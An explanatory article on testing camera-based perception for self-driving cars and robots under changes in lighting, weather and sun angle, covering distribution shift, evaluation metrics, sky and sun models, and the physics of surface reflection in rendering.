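# Testing camera-based perception for self-driving cars and robots under changes in lighting, weather and sun angle

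## What a camera measures and what a distribution shift test asks

Self-driving cars and many mobile robots rely on cameras to detect what is around them. A perception model, a program trained on many labelled pictures, turns the camera's images into information the vehicle can act on, such as the outlines of cars and pedestrians, the area of drivable road, the distance to an obstacle, or the vehicle's position. These models tend to do best on pictures like the ones they learned from, and clear daytime scenes dominate most of the large driving datasets, as Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) noted in *ACDC*. Engineers therefore also test the models at night, in fog, rain and snow, and with the sun low in the sky. Much of this testing uses artificial light, in altered photographs or computer-generated scenes, because real bad conditions are rare, dangerous and impossible to repeat exactly.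 It is often unclear how far the results hold outdoors.

A car approaches a road junction with a stop line, a traffic sign, a parked van and a pedestrian at the kerb. At noon the sun is high, shadows are short, and the white line stands out against the asphalt. Late in the afternoon the sun is straight ahead, a few degrees above the horizon. The sky around it is blank white in the image, the pedestrian is a dark outline, long shadows run towards the car, and the road surface shines. Almost every pixel has a different value, but a correct description of the junction is the same as at noon because the van, the sign and the pedestrian are in the same places.

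### From light to pixel

A pixel records how much light reached one point of the sensor from one direction. *Visibility Constrained Wide-band Illumination Spectrum Design for Seeing-in-the-Dark* (2023), a paper on lighting for night-time cameras, lists three factors that determine the amount: the light falling on the surface, the fraction the surface reflects, and the camera's sensitivity. The amount is the product of the three at each wavelength, summed over all wavelengths. *Simulations for Validation of Vision Systems* (2015) also accounts for the atmosphere, which outdoors scatters extra light into the line of sight, and for the camera's exposure time, white balance and response curve, which turn the incoming light into a stored number.

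Suppose that the asphalt around the stop line sends 10 units of light to the camera and the white paint sends 50. If a cloud halves the sunlight, the values fall to 5 and 25, but the paint is still five times as bright as the road, and a longer exposure restores nearly the same picture. If a low sun instead shines into the lens and scatters 200 units of stray light over the whole image (veiling glare), the values become 210 and 250, and the paint is only about 1.2 times as bright as the road. If the sensor cannot record more than 200, it records both as 200 and the line disappears. Halving the exposure lowers the values to 105 and 125, which makes the line faintly visible again, but it also halves the signal from the pedestrian in the shade.

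Some of the change in an image comes from the camera itself. *How to Train a CAT* (2017), a study of localisation under changing light, notes that modern cameras automatically adjust gain and white balance, which can change the image of a static scene. The appearance of glare also depends on shutter speed and exposure, according to *Robust Glare Detection* (Esfahani, 2021). A test result therefore applies to a model used with a particular camera and its settings.

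### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those it is used in. Let x be an image and y its correct label, for example "pedestrian, here". Then p(x) describes how often each kind of image occurs, and p(y|x) gives the correct label for an image. The kind of shift that matters most for light and weather is covariate shift, in which p(x) changes but p(y|x) stays the same. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) writes the training distribution as p_train(x)·p(y|x) and the test distribution as p_test(x)·p(y|x). The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates covariate shift with a classifier that learns cats and dogs from photographs and then has to sort cartoons.

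A model can fail in new conditions even when the correct answers stay the same. *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild* (2023), a thesis, explains that the stable link between image and label may hold only for some features of the image, and a model can learn to use others. For instance, a detector trained on images taken around noon might come to rely on the compact dark shadow beneath each car, which stretches across the next lane when the sun is low.

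The thesis also separates covariate shift from label shift, in which the mix of correct answers changes. Real recordings often contain both. A street at three in the morning is darker than at noon and has fewer pedestrians, so a difference in score between recordings from those two times is not due to light alone.

The definition assumes that the image still contains what the label describes, but with glare it may not. In the example above, two pixels that both read 200 could show a stop line or bare asphalt, and no model can determine which from those pixels. The survey *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) mentions a real case in a glare dataset, where sun reflecting off wet roads makes the road markings invisible.

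Sakaridis and colleagues met the same difficulty when they labelled 4,006 street images taken in fog, rain, snow and darkness, some with regions that even people cannot make out. They had also driven each route in clear daytime weather. Annotators first labelled what they could recognise in the bad image, then used the clear image and the original video to correct and complete the labels. A separate mask marks pixels whose label changed between the two rounds as "invalid". The labels in these regions are correct for the street, but the single image does not contain enough evidence for them, and the team added a score that rewards a model for low confidence there.

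Better training can fix a failure only if the image still contains the information the detector needs, so it helps to know which kind of failure a test has found. *GLARE* (2022), a dataset of traffic signs in sun glare, offers some evidence that much of this information survives glare. Standard sign detectors trained on LISA, an existing sign dataset, did much worse on the glare images, but training on glare images improved them significantly.

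### Tasks and scores

Five tasks recur in the tests, and bright light can disturb most of them. *How to deal with glare for improved perception of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) measured how reducing glare affected detection, recognition, tracking, depth estimation and lane detection.

| Task | Output of the model | Common score on single frames |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Boxes around vehicles, people, signs | Average precision |
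| Segmentation | A class for every pixel | mIoU |
| Depth | A distance for every pixel | Error as a fraction of the true distance |
| Localisation | The vehicle's position | Share of frames placed correctly |
| Steering | A steering angle or a path | Difference from an expert driver |

Intersection over union (IoU) measures how closely the pixels a model assigns to a class match the true ones. If a model marks 100 pixels as "car", the true car covers 100 pixels, and 80 are common to both, the IoU is 80 divided by the 120 pixels that belong to either, or 0.67. The mean IoU over all classes is called mIoU and is often given as a percentage. Scores for individual classes can differ widely from this mean. A model trained on Cityscapes, a set of clear-weather street scenes, had an mIoU of 38.0% on the bad-weather images of Sakaridis and colleagues, with an IoU of 71.9% for road and 27.7% for traffic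 signs.

For detection, a box counts as correct if its IoU with a true object exceeds a threshold. Researchers choose this threshold. For example, *Testing the Safety of Self-driving Vehicles by Simulating Perception and Prediction* (2020) used 0.5 for cars and 0.3 for pedestrians to select the correct boxes on which it measured prediction errors. Each box also has a confidence value. Lowering the minimum confidence finds more objects but also produces more false alarms. Average precision summarises this trade-off in one number between 0 and 1.

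Suppose a model's average precision falls from 0.60 at noon to 0.45 in low sun. The absolute loss is 0.15, and the relative loss is 0.15/0.60, or 25%. A second model that falls from 0.50 to 0.42 loses only 16%, so it looks more robust, but it still scores lower than the first in low sun.

The choice of measure also affects how robust a model looks in published results. *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2024) tests models that combine several camera views into a map seen from above. It applies eight kinds of artificial damage to the images, including darkness, fog and lost frames, and uses a detection score that combines average precision with errors in position, size, heading and speed. DETR3D scored 0.4224 on clean images and kept 70.77% of that on average, while Sparse4D scored 0.5438 and kept 55.04%. Sparse4D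 lost a much larger share of its score, but multiplying each clean score by the share kept gives about 0.30 for both models. Under darkness alone, the same calculation puts DETR3D ahead, at 0.279 to 0.251. To compare models, a reader needs the clean score, the score under the shift, and the condition to which each applies.

### Single frames and closed-loop tests

All the scores in the table come from fixed images. In a closed-loop test, the output steers a real or simulated vehicle, which changes what the camera records next. These tests measure collisions, lane departures, and how much of the route the vehicle completes. *Benchmarking Visual Localization for Autonomous Navigation* (2022) applied both approaches to the same methods under eleven light levels in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. An error-free controller drove the car for the frame score, while the car drove using the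 methods' position estimates for the failure rate.

*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) found that two models with identical prediction error can drive very differently. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) reports an even weaker relationship between prediction error and driving performance in simulation, and gives three reasons. Recorded driving is mostly uneventful, so the average error over it is a poor measure of how a model handles emergencies. A path half a lane too far left scores the same as one half a lane too far right, even if there is a lorry on the left. Small errors also add up once the vehicle acts on them.

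More recent evidence suggests that the disagreement depends on which frame score is used. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results for systems that plan a path from sensor data. Across seven systems, the distance between the planned and recorded paths had a rank correlation of −0.36 with the closed-loop driving score, where −1 would be perfect prediction. Seven systems are too few to distinguish a moderate relationship from none. A score that rates the planned path on collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort, instead of this distance, had a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight systems. Even so, the system that ranked third on recorded data came fifth in closed loop, because it drove cautiously and was penalized for slowness.

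None of these comparisons isolates light, but glare is a particular reason to expect a difference there. It lasts as long as the car drives towards the sun, so missed detections are likely to come in a row. A detector that misses a pedestrian in every tenth frame can have a similar score to one that misses the same number of frames consecutively. At 50 km/h, a car travels 28 metres during two seconds of consecutive misses.

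### Four sources of test images

The easiest way to obtain a test image is to alter a recorded one. The benchmark by Xie and colleagues darkens photographs with a scale factor of 0.5, 0.4 or 0.3. Every object and label stays in place, so any change in the score comes from the alteration. However, the shadows also stay where they were in the original photograph and the street lamps stay off, so this synthetic corruption tests only the darkness of night.

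Recording in real bad conditions includes all the physics but gives testers less control. Sakaridis and colleagues matched their clear and adverse drives by GPS, but traffic differed between the two, and they mounted the camera in front of the windscreen in clear weather and behind it in fog, rain and snow. Testers also cannot record the same junction at ten different sun elevations on demand. Labelling took Sakaridis and colleagues 3.3 hours per image on average.

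A simulator can provide that, with perfect labels, and it permits closed-loop tests. Its images are only as good as its models of light, surfaces and camera. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a simulator can mislead. It can be easier than reality, so that failures go unnoticed and the test creates false confidence, or it can introduce faults of its own, so that engineers spend their time on false alarms. Of the 235 studies reviewed, only 61 reported more than one kind of measure, such as image realism together with driving behaviour.

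Relighting reconstructs a scene from a recorded drive and renders it under lighting the tester chooses, while keeping the real streets and traffic. Its weak point is the reconstruction, which has to separate the colour of each surface from the light that fell on it during the recording. Lambertenghi and colleagues class such images as synthetic, even though the scene comes from real measurements.

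### The operational design domain

A score under low sun or heavy rain means little without a statement of where the system is supposed to work, known as its operational design domain. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), quoting the industry standard SAE J3016, defines this as the operating conditions under which a system "is specifically designed to function", including restrictions on environment, geography and time of day. ASAM, a standards body for the car industry, gives the example of a motorway system for dry conditions only. Standardland's *ODD* describes a vehicle that operates in daylight at up to 25 mph. A draft global UN regulation would require makers to describe weather and lighting in the domain, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

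The domain determines which images belong in the test and how much each should count. The earlier detector scores 0.60 normally and 0.45 in low sun. If low sun makes up 5% of driving, the weighted average is 0.59, which almost hides the drop. If low sun makes up half the test set, the average is 0.53. Reporting each condition separately keeps the drop visible, provided the conditions are defined narrowly enough. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (Mallak and Maalouf, 2026) measures shift by counting how many of five factors have changed, including season, weather and time of day. In its closed-loop simulations, changing from day to night reduced performance by about 31%, and changing from dry to rain reduced it by about 7%. But the paper divides time of day only into day and night, so the junction at noon and the junction in low sun both count as "day".

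What counts as a pass also depends on the domain. The system has to drive safely within it, but should hand over to a human driver or bring the vehicle to a safe state when conditions fall outside it. A test in fog beyond the stated limit checks for that handover or safe state. The University of York's *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment* advises that further restrictions may be necessary if a maker cannot demonstrate sufficient safety within the stated conditions. For the daylight-only vehicle, these could be a minimum sun elevation or a ban on driving towards the sun in the last hour before sunset.

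## Modelling sunlight and skylight

The sun's position depends only on date, time and place, so a minimum sun elevation, like the one suggested for the daylight-only vehicle, can be converted into hours of the day. The sun's brightness and colour are harder to calculate because they also depend on haze and cloud. A simulated test needs all three. The position determines where shadows and glare fall, and the brightness determines how strong they are.

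### The sun's position

The elevation h of the sun follows from one formula:

sin h = sin(latitude) × sin(declination) + cos(latitude) × cos(declination) × cos(hour angle)

The declination is the latitude at which the sun is directly overhead at noon on a given date. It ranges from +23.4° at the June solstice to −23.4° at the December solstice. The hour angle increases by 15° for every hour after solar noon, when the sun is highest. Time zones and summer time can put solar noon an hour or more away from 12:00 on the clock.

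On a street at 40° north at the winter solstice, the hour angle at 15:30 solar time is 3.5 × 15 = 52.5°. The first product in the formula is 0.643 × (−0.398) = −0.256, and the second is 0.766 × 0.917 × 0.609 = 0.428. Their sum is 0.172, which puts the sun about 10° above the horizon. A pedestrian 1.7 m tall then casts a shadow of 1.7/tan h, or almost 10 m, compared with 3.4 m at noon. By 16:00 the sun is at 5.5° and the shadow is nearly 18 m long. Setting the clock half an hour late at 15:30 therefore almost doubles the length of every shadow in the scene, while the same error at noon changes the pedestrian's shadow by only a few centimetres.

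The sun's compass direction comes from a similar formula. At 15:30 on that day the sun is about 48° west of south, so a car heading south-west has it almost straight ahead, while a car going the other way has it behind.

The sun's elevation, h, also changes how much direct light each surface receives. Direct light is proportional to sin h on a flat road and to cos h on an upright surface facing the sun. With the sun at 10°, the back of a van that faces the sun receives nearly six times as much direct light as the road beside it. Upright surfaces facing away from the sun receive no direct light, which is why the pedestrian at the junction appears as a dark outline.

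### Direct sun and scattered sky

Direct sunlight comes straight from the sun's disk and casts sharp shadows. Skylight is sunlight that air and airborne particles have scattered, and it arrives from the whole sky. A spot in shadow receives only skylight and whatever nearby surfaces reflect. If the sun sends 80 units of light to a road and the sky sends 20, sunlit asphalt is five times as bright as shaded asphalt. If a simulator doubles the skylight by mistake, the ratio falls to 120/40, or three. Changing the exposure cannot correct this, because it scales both areas equally.

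The sun's disk is 0.5° across and covers about one part in 105,000 of the visible sky. *Towards Physically-Based Sky-Modeling For Image Based Lighting* (Maquignaz, 2025) found that four pixels supplied 55% of the light in a 512 × 512 image of one sky photographed in Quebec. *Full Dynamic Range Sky-Modelling For Image Based Lighting* (Maquignaz, 2026) gives a general split of two thirds from the sun and one third from scattering, citing *A Qualitative and Quantitative Evaluation of 8 Clear Sky Models* (Bruneton, 2016). Bruneton's one third, however, is the share of skylight that has scattered more than once. The split between sun and sky varies with haze, cloud and elevation, so no single fraction suits every test.

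Illuminance, measured in lux, is the amount of visible light that falls on a surface. A road receives very roughly 100,000 lux at noon on a clear summer day, a few hundred around sunset, and 3 when the sun is 6° below the horizon. Street lamps provide roughly 10 lux, so they replace the sky as the main source of light during twilight.

Kittler and Darula (2014) describe five years of measurements from Bratislava under skies with an even layer of cloud. The ground most often received about 20% of the light that a horizontal surface would receive above the atmosphere. Their formula for the brightness of such a sky implies that a surface facing the sun above the atmosphere receives about 134,000 lux. The ground under the cloud therefore gets about 23,000 lux when the sun is 60° above the horizon, and about 4,700 lux when it is at 10°.

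With the sun at 10°, the same formula gives a luminance (brightness as seen from the ground) of about 1,500 candela per square metre for the overcast sky directly overhead. A rule that Bruneton quotes for clear skies gives about 700 in fairly clean air. This matters for exposure because the grey sky overhead is about twice as bright as the blue one, although the scene below it has no sunlit surfaces.

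### How the air colours the light

Bruneton summarises the physics behind the clear-sky models. Air molecules scatter light in proportion to 1/wavelength⁴, so they scatter blue light at 440 nanometres almost six times as strongly as red light at 680. This makes the sky blue. It also makes a low sun look orange, because its light crosses much more air and loses most of its blue. The density of the molecules hardly changes with the weather.

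Aerosols, which are particles of dust, smoke and moisture, vary far more. They scatter light mainly forwards, which produces the white glow around the sun. Bruneton fitted an aerosol density to measurements of a clear sky in New York State. At that density, aerosols remove about 6% of green light when the sun is overhead and roughly 30% when it is 10° above the horizon. An error in the assumed aerosol density therefore affects scenes with low sun most.

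Many sky models describe haze with a single number, turbidity, which is the ratio of the total scattering along a vertical path to the scattering that pure air would cause. A value of 2 means very clear air, and turbidity can reach 10 on a hazy day.

### Sky formulas from Perez to Prague

In 1993, Perez, Seals and Michalsky published their all-weather model for calculating daylight in buildings. It gives the relative luminance of any point in the sky based on the point's angle from the zenith (directly overhead), ζ, and its angle from the sun, γ.

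L(ζ, γ) = [1 + a × exp(b/cos ζ)] × [1 + c × exp(d × γ) + e × cos²γ]

The first bracket describes how brightness changes from zenith to horizon. The coefficient a sets whether the horizon is brighter or darker than the zenith, and b sets how quickly the brightness changes. In the second bracket, c sets the strength of the glow around the sun and d sets its width. The last term, which contains e, brightens the sky both near the sun and opposite it, as scattering by air molecules does.

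The values a = −1, b = −0.32, c = 10, d = −3 and e = 0.45 are typical of a clear sky. With the sun at 10° elevation, they give a relative luminance of 9.6 for the sky right beside the sun, 0.32 at the zenith, and 1.2 at the same height on the opposite side. A camera facing the sun therefore has a background about eight times as bright as one facing away, even before the sun's disk is added.

The model takes as inputs the sun's position and two measures of the sky's clearness and brightness, calculated from the direct and scattered sunlight that a weather station records. It uses these to select the five coefficients, then scales the result to match the measured total. This lets it represent anything from a clear to an overcast sky, but always as a smooth pattern, so under broken cloud it gives an average sky with no cloud edges. It also has no colour, which *Evaluation of Sky Spectra and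 Sky Models in Daylighting Simulations* (2024) describes as a typical limitation of daylight simulation.

Preetham, Shirley and Smits added colour in 1999. According to Bruneton, they used an earlier simulation of scattering to compute the sky for many sun positions and turbidities, then fitted Perez's formula to the results. Given the sun's position and the turbidity, the model returns the colour or full spectrum of every part of the sky with almost no computation. It comes with separate formulas for the haze in front of distant objects and for the sun itself. The fit covers only an observer on the ground and a sun above the horizon, so the model does not cover twilight. Its colours and relative brightness are least reliable near the sun and the horizon, which is the part of the sky in front of a driver facing the sunset.

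Hošek and Wilkie revised this approach in 2012. Their formula has more adjustable terms, and they fitted it to the output of a path tracer, a program that simulates many rays of light travelling through the air. It also takes the ground's albedo as an input. Light reflected by the ground scatters back down from the sky, so the sky is brighter over snow than over a dark forest. The model still works only when the sun is above the horizon, because the pattern of light at sunrise and sunset needs a different formula. Unlike Preetham's, it has no companion model for haze over distance, so a simulator has to add that from elsewhere.

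The Prague model, which Wilkie and colleagues published in 2021, removes some of these limits. It has four parameters: the sun's elevation, the observer's altitude, the ground albedo, and visibility, which replaces turbidity (Maquignaz, 2024, *Towards Physically-Based Sky-Modeling*). The model works until the sun is about 4° below the horizon, which covers the first part of twilight, and it includes haze between the camera and distant objects. But it doesn't include clouds, so a tester who wants the sun to appear and disappear behind broken cloud needs a cloud simulation, a photograph or a learned model.

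### Sky models against measured skies

In *A framework for the experimental comparison of solar and skydome illumination*, Kider, Knowlton and colleagues (2014) built equipment to check such models against real skies. A scanner measured the spectrum of the light from individual directions, a pyranometer measured the total from the whole hemisphere, and a camera took high-dynamic-range pictures. The data cover 81 directions at 17 times between 9:30 and 13:30, and each spectrum runs from 350 to 2,500 nanometres in 1-nanometre steps. They compared seven models with the measurements over the visible range.

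Bruneton later tested eight models against the same measurements. Kider's team had found two early models by Nishita and colleagues the most accurate, but Bruneton ranked them in the middle, with his own model and a variant of it at the top. His table gives the root mean square error, a typical error that weights large misses heavily, in milliwatts per square metre per steradian per nanometre.

| Model | Scattering events included | Sun below horizon | Error |
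|---|---|---|---|
| Bruneton, Elek | All | Yes | 11.3 |
| Haber | Several | Yes | 14.7 |
| Nishita 1996 | Up to two | Yes | 18.3 |
| Nishita 1993 | One | Yes | 26.6 |
| Hošek-Wilkie | All | No | 41.5 |
| O'Neal | One | Yes | 49.5 |
| Preetham | Up to two | No | 88.1 |

Preetham's model made the sky about twice as bright as it really was, which is roughly the error in the shadow example above. The Hošek-Wilkie model was also too bright over most of the sky, but too dark near the sun. Both results surprised Bruneton. Preetham's team had fitted its formula to Nishita's 1996 model, which is slightly too dark. Bruneton suspects that the errors come from the data used for the fits, and expects that similar formulas fitted directly to measurements would be much more accurate.

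Bruneton was evaluating his own model, which is some reason to be cautious about the ranking. He also had no measurements of the haze on those days, so he estimated it by adjusting libRadtran, a standard program in atmospheric science, until its output matched the measured sky. He then gave the same values to the other models, which favours those that solve the same equations as libRadtran. But when he used the turbidity that best suited each simple formula, the errors hardly changed (86 for Preetham and 41.45 for Hošek-Wilkie), so the choice of haze does not explain their poor results.

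It also does not explain the conflict with Kider's team. Bruneton argues that his ranking of the models is more plausible because models with fewer approximations are more accurate in it, and because his results for Preetham match an earlier independent study. His own model also agrees closely with libRadtran. The supplement by Kider and colleagues describes an unexplained midday bump in the total light from Bruneton's model and from a 2013 version of Hošek-Wilkie, although the team had run the models' original code and checked the solar functions. Two careful groups used the same published models and the same measurements and still disagreed about which models were accurate. A sky model's name in a simulator's documentation is therefore weak evidence that the simulated light is accurate, unless someone has compared the simulator's output with a real sky.

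For driving tests, a bigger limitation is the time of day. The team measured at Cornell University in May, between mid-morning and early afternoon, when the elevation formula puts the sun no lower than about 35°. The errors in the table therefore apply to a high sun and a clear sky. They aren't direct evidence of any model's accuracy when the sun is at 10°, where glare and long shadows cause the most concern.

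Every model Bruneton compared, including libRadtran as he set it up, made the sky too dark close to the sun. He attributes this to their simple formula for aerosol scattering, which is inaccurate at scattering angles below about 20° and lacks the strong forward peak of real particles. This error is likely to carry over to simulated camera tests. A camera on a vehicle driving into the sun points at this part of the sky, so the tests may make objects there easier to pick out than they are outdoors.

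Bruneton also found that including the polarisation of light changed the simulated sky very little. Calculating three wavelengths instead of 40 changed most models' errors by less than 1 unit, provided the program converted them to red, green and blue correctly. Some published code uses the three values as colours without this conversion, which made the sky noticeably less accurate. Better aerosol data would improve accuracy most. The supplement by Kider and colleagues is consistent with this. The Haber model was too bright when they assumed smooth, plausible atmospheric conditions and too dark when they used real weather data for that hour.

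Human judgement is a poor substitute for these measurements. Bruneton showed 25 people pairs of rendered skies and asked which looked more realistic. They rejected the least accurate models, Preetham's and O'Neal's, but could not reliably tell several of the others apart. For a morning sky, they preferred Bruneton's own model, rendered with the faulty colour conversion, to the more accurate Elek version. He traced this to an accidental white-balance effect, and when he added a similar effect to the Elek image, people liked it just as much.

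### Photographed skies and the missing sun

A photograph of the whole sky removes the need to calculate clouds. The usual method, described by Inanici (2010), is to take several pictures at different exposures and merge them. Short exposures record the bright regions, and long exposures record the dark ones. Software divides each usable pixel value by its exposure time and averages the results to produce a high-dynamic-range image, with values proportional to real light. A renderer can then treat every pixel as a small light source. This technique is called image-based lighting, and Cauwerts (2018) describes it for virtual rooms.

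Inanici puts the error of such photographs at about 10%. Mao (2023) cites an earlier camera system that deviated by 5% to 20% from a spectroradiometer, an instrument that measures the spectrum of light. These errors are small compared with Preetham's factor of two, but they apply only where the camera has not reached its limit.

The sun is usually brighter than the maximum value a camera can record. Dividing the 134,000 lux outside the atmosphere by the solid angle of the sun's disk gives a luminance about 600,000 times that of clear blue sky overhead at midday. This ratio is about 19 photographic stops, each of which is a doubling. Maquignaz puts the range of an average outdoor scene, including its shadows, at 22 stops. A 12-bit camera file has 4,096 brightness levels. If the blue sky is at half the maximum value, the camera records the sun as just twice as bright as the sky. Merging ordinary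 exposures often still leaves the sun far too dim.

The loss is almost invisible in the sky image, where the sun is a white spot either way, but it has a large effect on the rendered scene. The sun's disk covers only 1/105,000 of the sky, so if it is just twice as bright as the rest, it adds almost no light. The scene then has the soft light of an overcast day, even though the sky is blue. Maquignaz showed this by reducing the range of a real sky step by step from 14.2 stops to 1, while correcting the overall exposure. The sky images still looked the same, but the shadows in the rendered scenes became softer and the colours shifted. A detector could therefore pass a test for strong shadows under such a sky even though the scene contained no strong shadows.

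Stumpfel's 2004 thesis describes how to photograph the sun directly by putting dark filters in front of the lens and carefully calibrating how much light they block. Researchers at Université Laval used this method to photograph the sky over Quebec City from 2014 to 2016, producing a database of more than 34,000 images. The supplement by Kider and colleagues lists two simpler corrections for photographs that don't record the sun's full brightness: raising the contrast of the whole image, or adding a sun from a formula such as Preetham's. The second can count the sun twice if the photograph still contains part of it. Kider's team tried a combination that looked pleasing, but found no good way to check that its light was physically correct.

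Shrinking a sky image can lose the sun's disk, even if the original capture was complete. Preserving the disk requires an image of at least 512 × 512 pixels. In Maquignaz's 2026 tests, the average dynamic range of the real skies fell from 9.44 stops at that size to 8.54 at 256 × 256, because the smaller image mixes the disk with the sky around it.

Collections of measured skies have also grown. SENSEable Design Lab's *The Sky Dome Spectral Energy Project* continues the Cornell work with 453 captures over 16 days, under clear, cloudy and mixed skies, each with matching spectral measurements. *Real-time spectral radiance estimation of hemispherical clear skies* trained a model to predict the full spectrum from a photograph and the time, with an error of 7.5% across 81 points. That result applies only to clear skies. Photographs are also limited because each one records the sky at a single place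 and time. A tester who moves the sun in a photograph must also move the shadows and bright edges of the clouds.

### Learned skies

Learned sky models are designed to combine the realism of photographs with the control that a formula gives. A neural network trains on thousands of captured skies, then generates new ones with the sun and clouds where the user puts them. CloudNet adds clouds to a Hošek-Wilkie sky, SkyGAN adds them to a Prague sky, and Text2Light generates a scene from a written description. AllSky (Maquignaz, 2024 and 2025) and Icarus (Maquignaz, 2026) generate skies from a simple map that marks the sun, the clouds and the clear sky.

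Maquignaz compared the dynamic range and total light of generated skies with those of real ones. Dynamic range is the number of stops between the brightest and darkest pixels. Total light is the sum over all pixels, each weighted by the area of sky it covers. The table shows the errors calculated from the published averages.

| Model | Image width (pixels) | Range error (stops) | Total light error |
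|---|---|---|---|
| CloudNet | 512 | −6.4 | −50% |
| CloudNet with added sun | 512 | +1.7 | +97% |
| SkyGAN | 256 | −0.4 | −28% |
| AllSky, detailed cloud outlines | 512 | −0.9 | −28% |
| AllSky, hand-drawn cloud outlines | 512 | +0.8 | +33% |
| Icarus, style copied from a photograph | 512 | −0.1 | +1% |
| Icarus, random style | 256 | +0.5 | +6% |

CloudNet produced a sun that was more than 80 times too dim. Adding the sun from the Hošek-Wilkie formula overcorrected, and the disk shone through clouds that should have hidden it. A common measure of visual similarity was 0.17 with and without the added sun, although adding it almost quadrupled the total light. Text2Light produced about 95% too little light until Maquignaz matched its exposure to a real photograph. A tester inventing a new sky would have no such photograph.

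Most of these networks compress brightness values before training, so that the sun does not outweigh everything else. The difficulty arises when they expand the values again afterwards, because this magnifies errors. In AllSky, a 5% error in the compressed value raised the sun from 14 stops to 16, making it four times as bright. Icarus instead generates several ordinary exposures of the same sky, at relative exposure times such as 1, 1/256 and 1/32,768, and merges them as a photographer would. Maquignaz calculates that the darkest exposure would have to be wrong by 88% to cause the same two-stop error.

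In the 2026 paper, the retrained AllSky gave 30% too much light at the larger size, and its brightest point was about 2.6 times too bright. The corresponding errors for Icarus were 1% and 3% with the better of two general merging methods. The version of Icarus that achieved this takes the appearance of the clouds from a real photograph, but the photograph is clipped, so the network still has to estimate the sun's brightness. The version that generates its own clouds had larger errors, and the paper reports it only at the smaller size. All the figures are averages over many skies, so a sun that is too bright in one image can offset one that is too dim in another.

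A learned sky model is most useful under broken cloud, but its accuracy is also hardest to check there. In the Quebec photographs, Maquignaz found no simple relation between the sun's elevation, the amount of cloud and the resulting light. A thin cloud edge can dim the sun slightly or hide it, and a map of cloud positions does not show which. The training and test images for Icarus come from one city, and the database is not calibrated in physical units. The low errors therefore show only that Icarus can reproduce the balance of sun and sky in Quebec. A tester who needs to simulate a dusty summer evening in Phoenix would have to measure skies there first.

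## Modelling how roads, signs and vehicles reflect light

Most of the light that reaches a car's camera has reflected off a road, a sign or another vehicle. A simulator therefore needs a rule for calculating the light each surface reflects towards the camera, whatever direction the sunlight and skylight come from. These rules matter most when the sun is low. Even dry asphalt shines at the shallow angle from which a camera sees the road ahead, although it looks matt to someone standing on it.

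### The rendering equation

Kajiya and, independently, Immel and colleagues introduced the central formula of computer graphics in 1986:

L_o(p, ω_o) = L_e(p, ω_o) + ∫ f(p, ω_o, ω_i) × L_i(p, ω_i) × cos θ_i dω_i

L_o is the radiance leaving point p in the direction ω_o, towards the camera. L_e is the light the point emits, which is zero for asphalt and large for a headlamp. The integral adds up the light arriving from every direction ω_i above the surface. For each direction, it multiplies the arriving radiance L_i by f, which determines how much of that light the surface reflects towards the camera, and by cos θ_i. θ_i is the angle between the arriving light and a line perpendicular to the surface, and its cosine accounts for slanting light spreading over a larger area.

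The textbook for pbrt, a research renderer, derives the equation from energy balance in *13.1 The Light Transport Equation*. The light leaving a point must equal the light the point emits plus the light it scatters. The light arriving at one surface has usually left another, so the unknown quantity appears on both sides of the equation. Except in very simple scenes, no formula gives the solution, so programs estimate it by tracing many random rays.

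Developers can find errors in a renderer by testing it on scenes with exact solutions, such as the inside of a glowing sphere. If every point on the sphere emits 1 unit of light and has an albedo of 0.5, the total light leaving each point is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ..., or 2 units. A renderer that stops after one reflection gives 1.5.

Outdoors, the missing reflections mostly affect shaded surfaces. Suppose again that the sun sends 80 units of light to the road and the sky sends 20. The shaded side of a pedestrian faces half the sky and half the ground. It receives 10 units from the sky, plus 5 from asphalt with an albedo of 0.1 or 40 from snow with an albedo of 0.8. A simulator that ignores light from the ground gives that side 10 units in both cases. Simulators that run in real time approximate much of this calculation.

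### The BRDF and its two constraints

The function f in the equation is the BRDF, the ratio of the radiance leaving in one direction to the light falling on the surface from another. Each direction is described by two angles, so the BRDF depends on four angles and on wavelength. *4.3 Surface Reflection*, another part of the pbrt textbook, gives two constraints that a physically valid BRDF must meet.

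Reciprocity means that swapping the lamp and camera leaves the BRDF, f, unchanged. Energy conservation means that a surface cannot reflect more light than it receives, so for light from any one direction, the integral of f × cos θ over all outgoing directions is at most 1. The BRDF itself can be far greater than 1 because a polished surface concentrates its reflection into a narrow beam.

Older graphics programs often broke both rules. The reflection model that Phong published in 1975 was neither reciprocal nor energy conserving, according to the textbook's *Further Reading*. A material that breaks energy conservation may look fine under the light its designer used but appear too bright when a tester lowers the sun.

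The simplest valid BRDF describes a perfectly matt, or Lambertian, surface. UMBC's *Reflectance* shows that this BRDF equals albedo/π for all directions. The surface therefore looks equally bright from every viewing angle. Under 100,000 lux, asphalt with an albedo of 0.1 has a luminance of 100,000 × 0.1/π, or about 3,200 candela per square metre, and paint with an albedo of 0.5 has five times that. The model suits unvarnished wood and dry soil better than car paint or a road seen from a driver's seat.

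### Microfacets and roughness

Microfacet models treat a rough surface as a mass of mirrors too small for the camera to see. Torrance and Sparrow developed the approach in 1967, and Cook and Torrance brought a variant into wide use in computer graphics in the early 1980s. The BRDF is

f = D × F × G / (4 × cos θ_i × cos θ_o)

D describes how many of the small mirrors are tilted to reflect the light into the camera. F is the fraction of light each mirror reflects, and G is the fraction of mirrors that no neighbour hides from the light or the camera. Renderers usually add a Lambertian term for light that enters the material, scatters inside and comes out coloured. A red car looks red because of this scattered light, but its highlights are white because they reflect off the surface.

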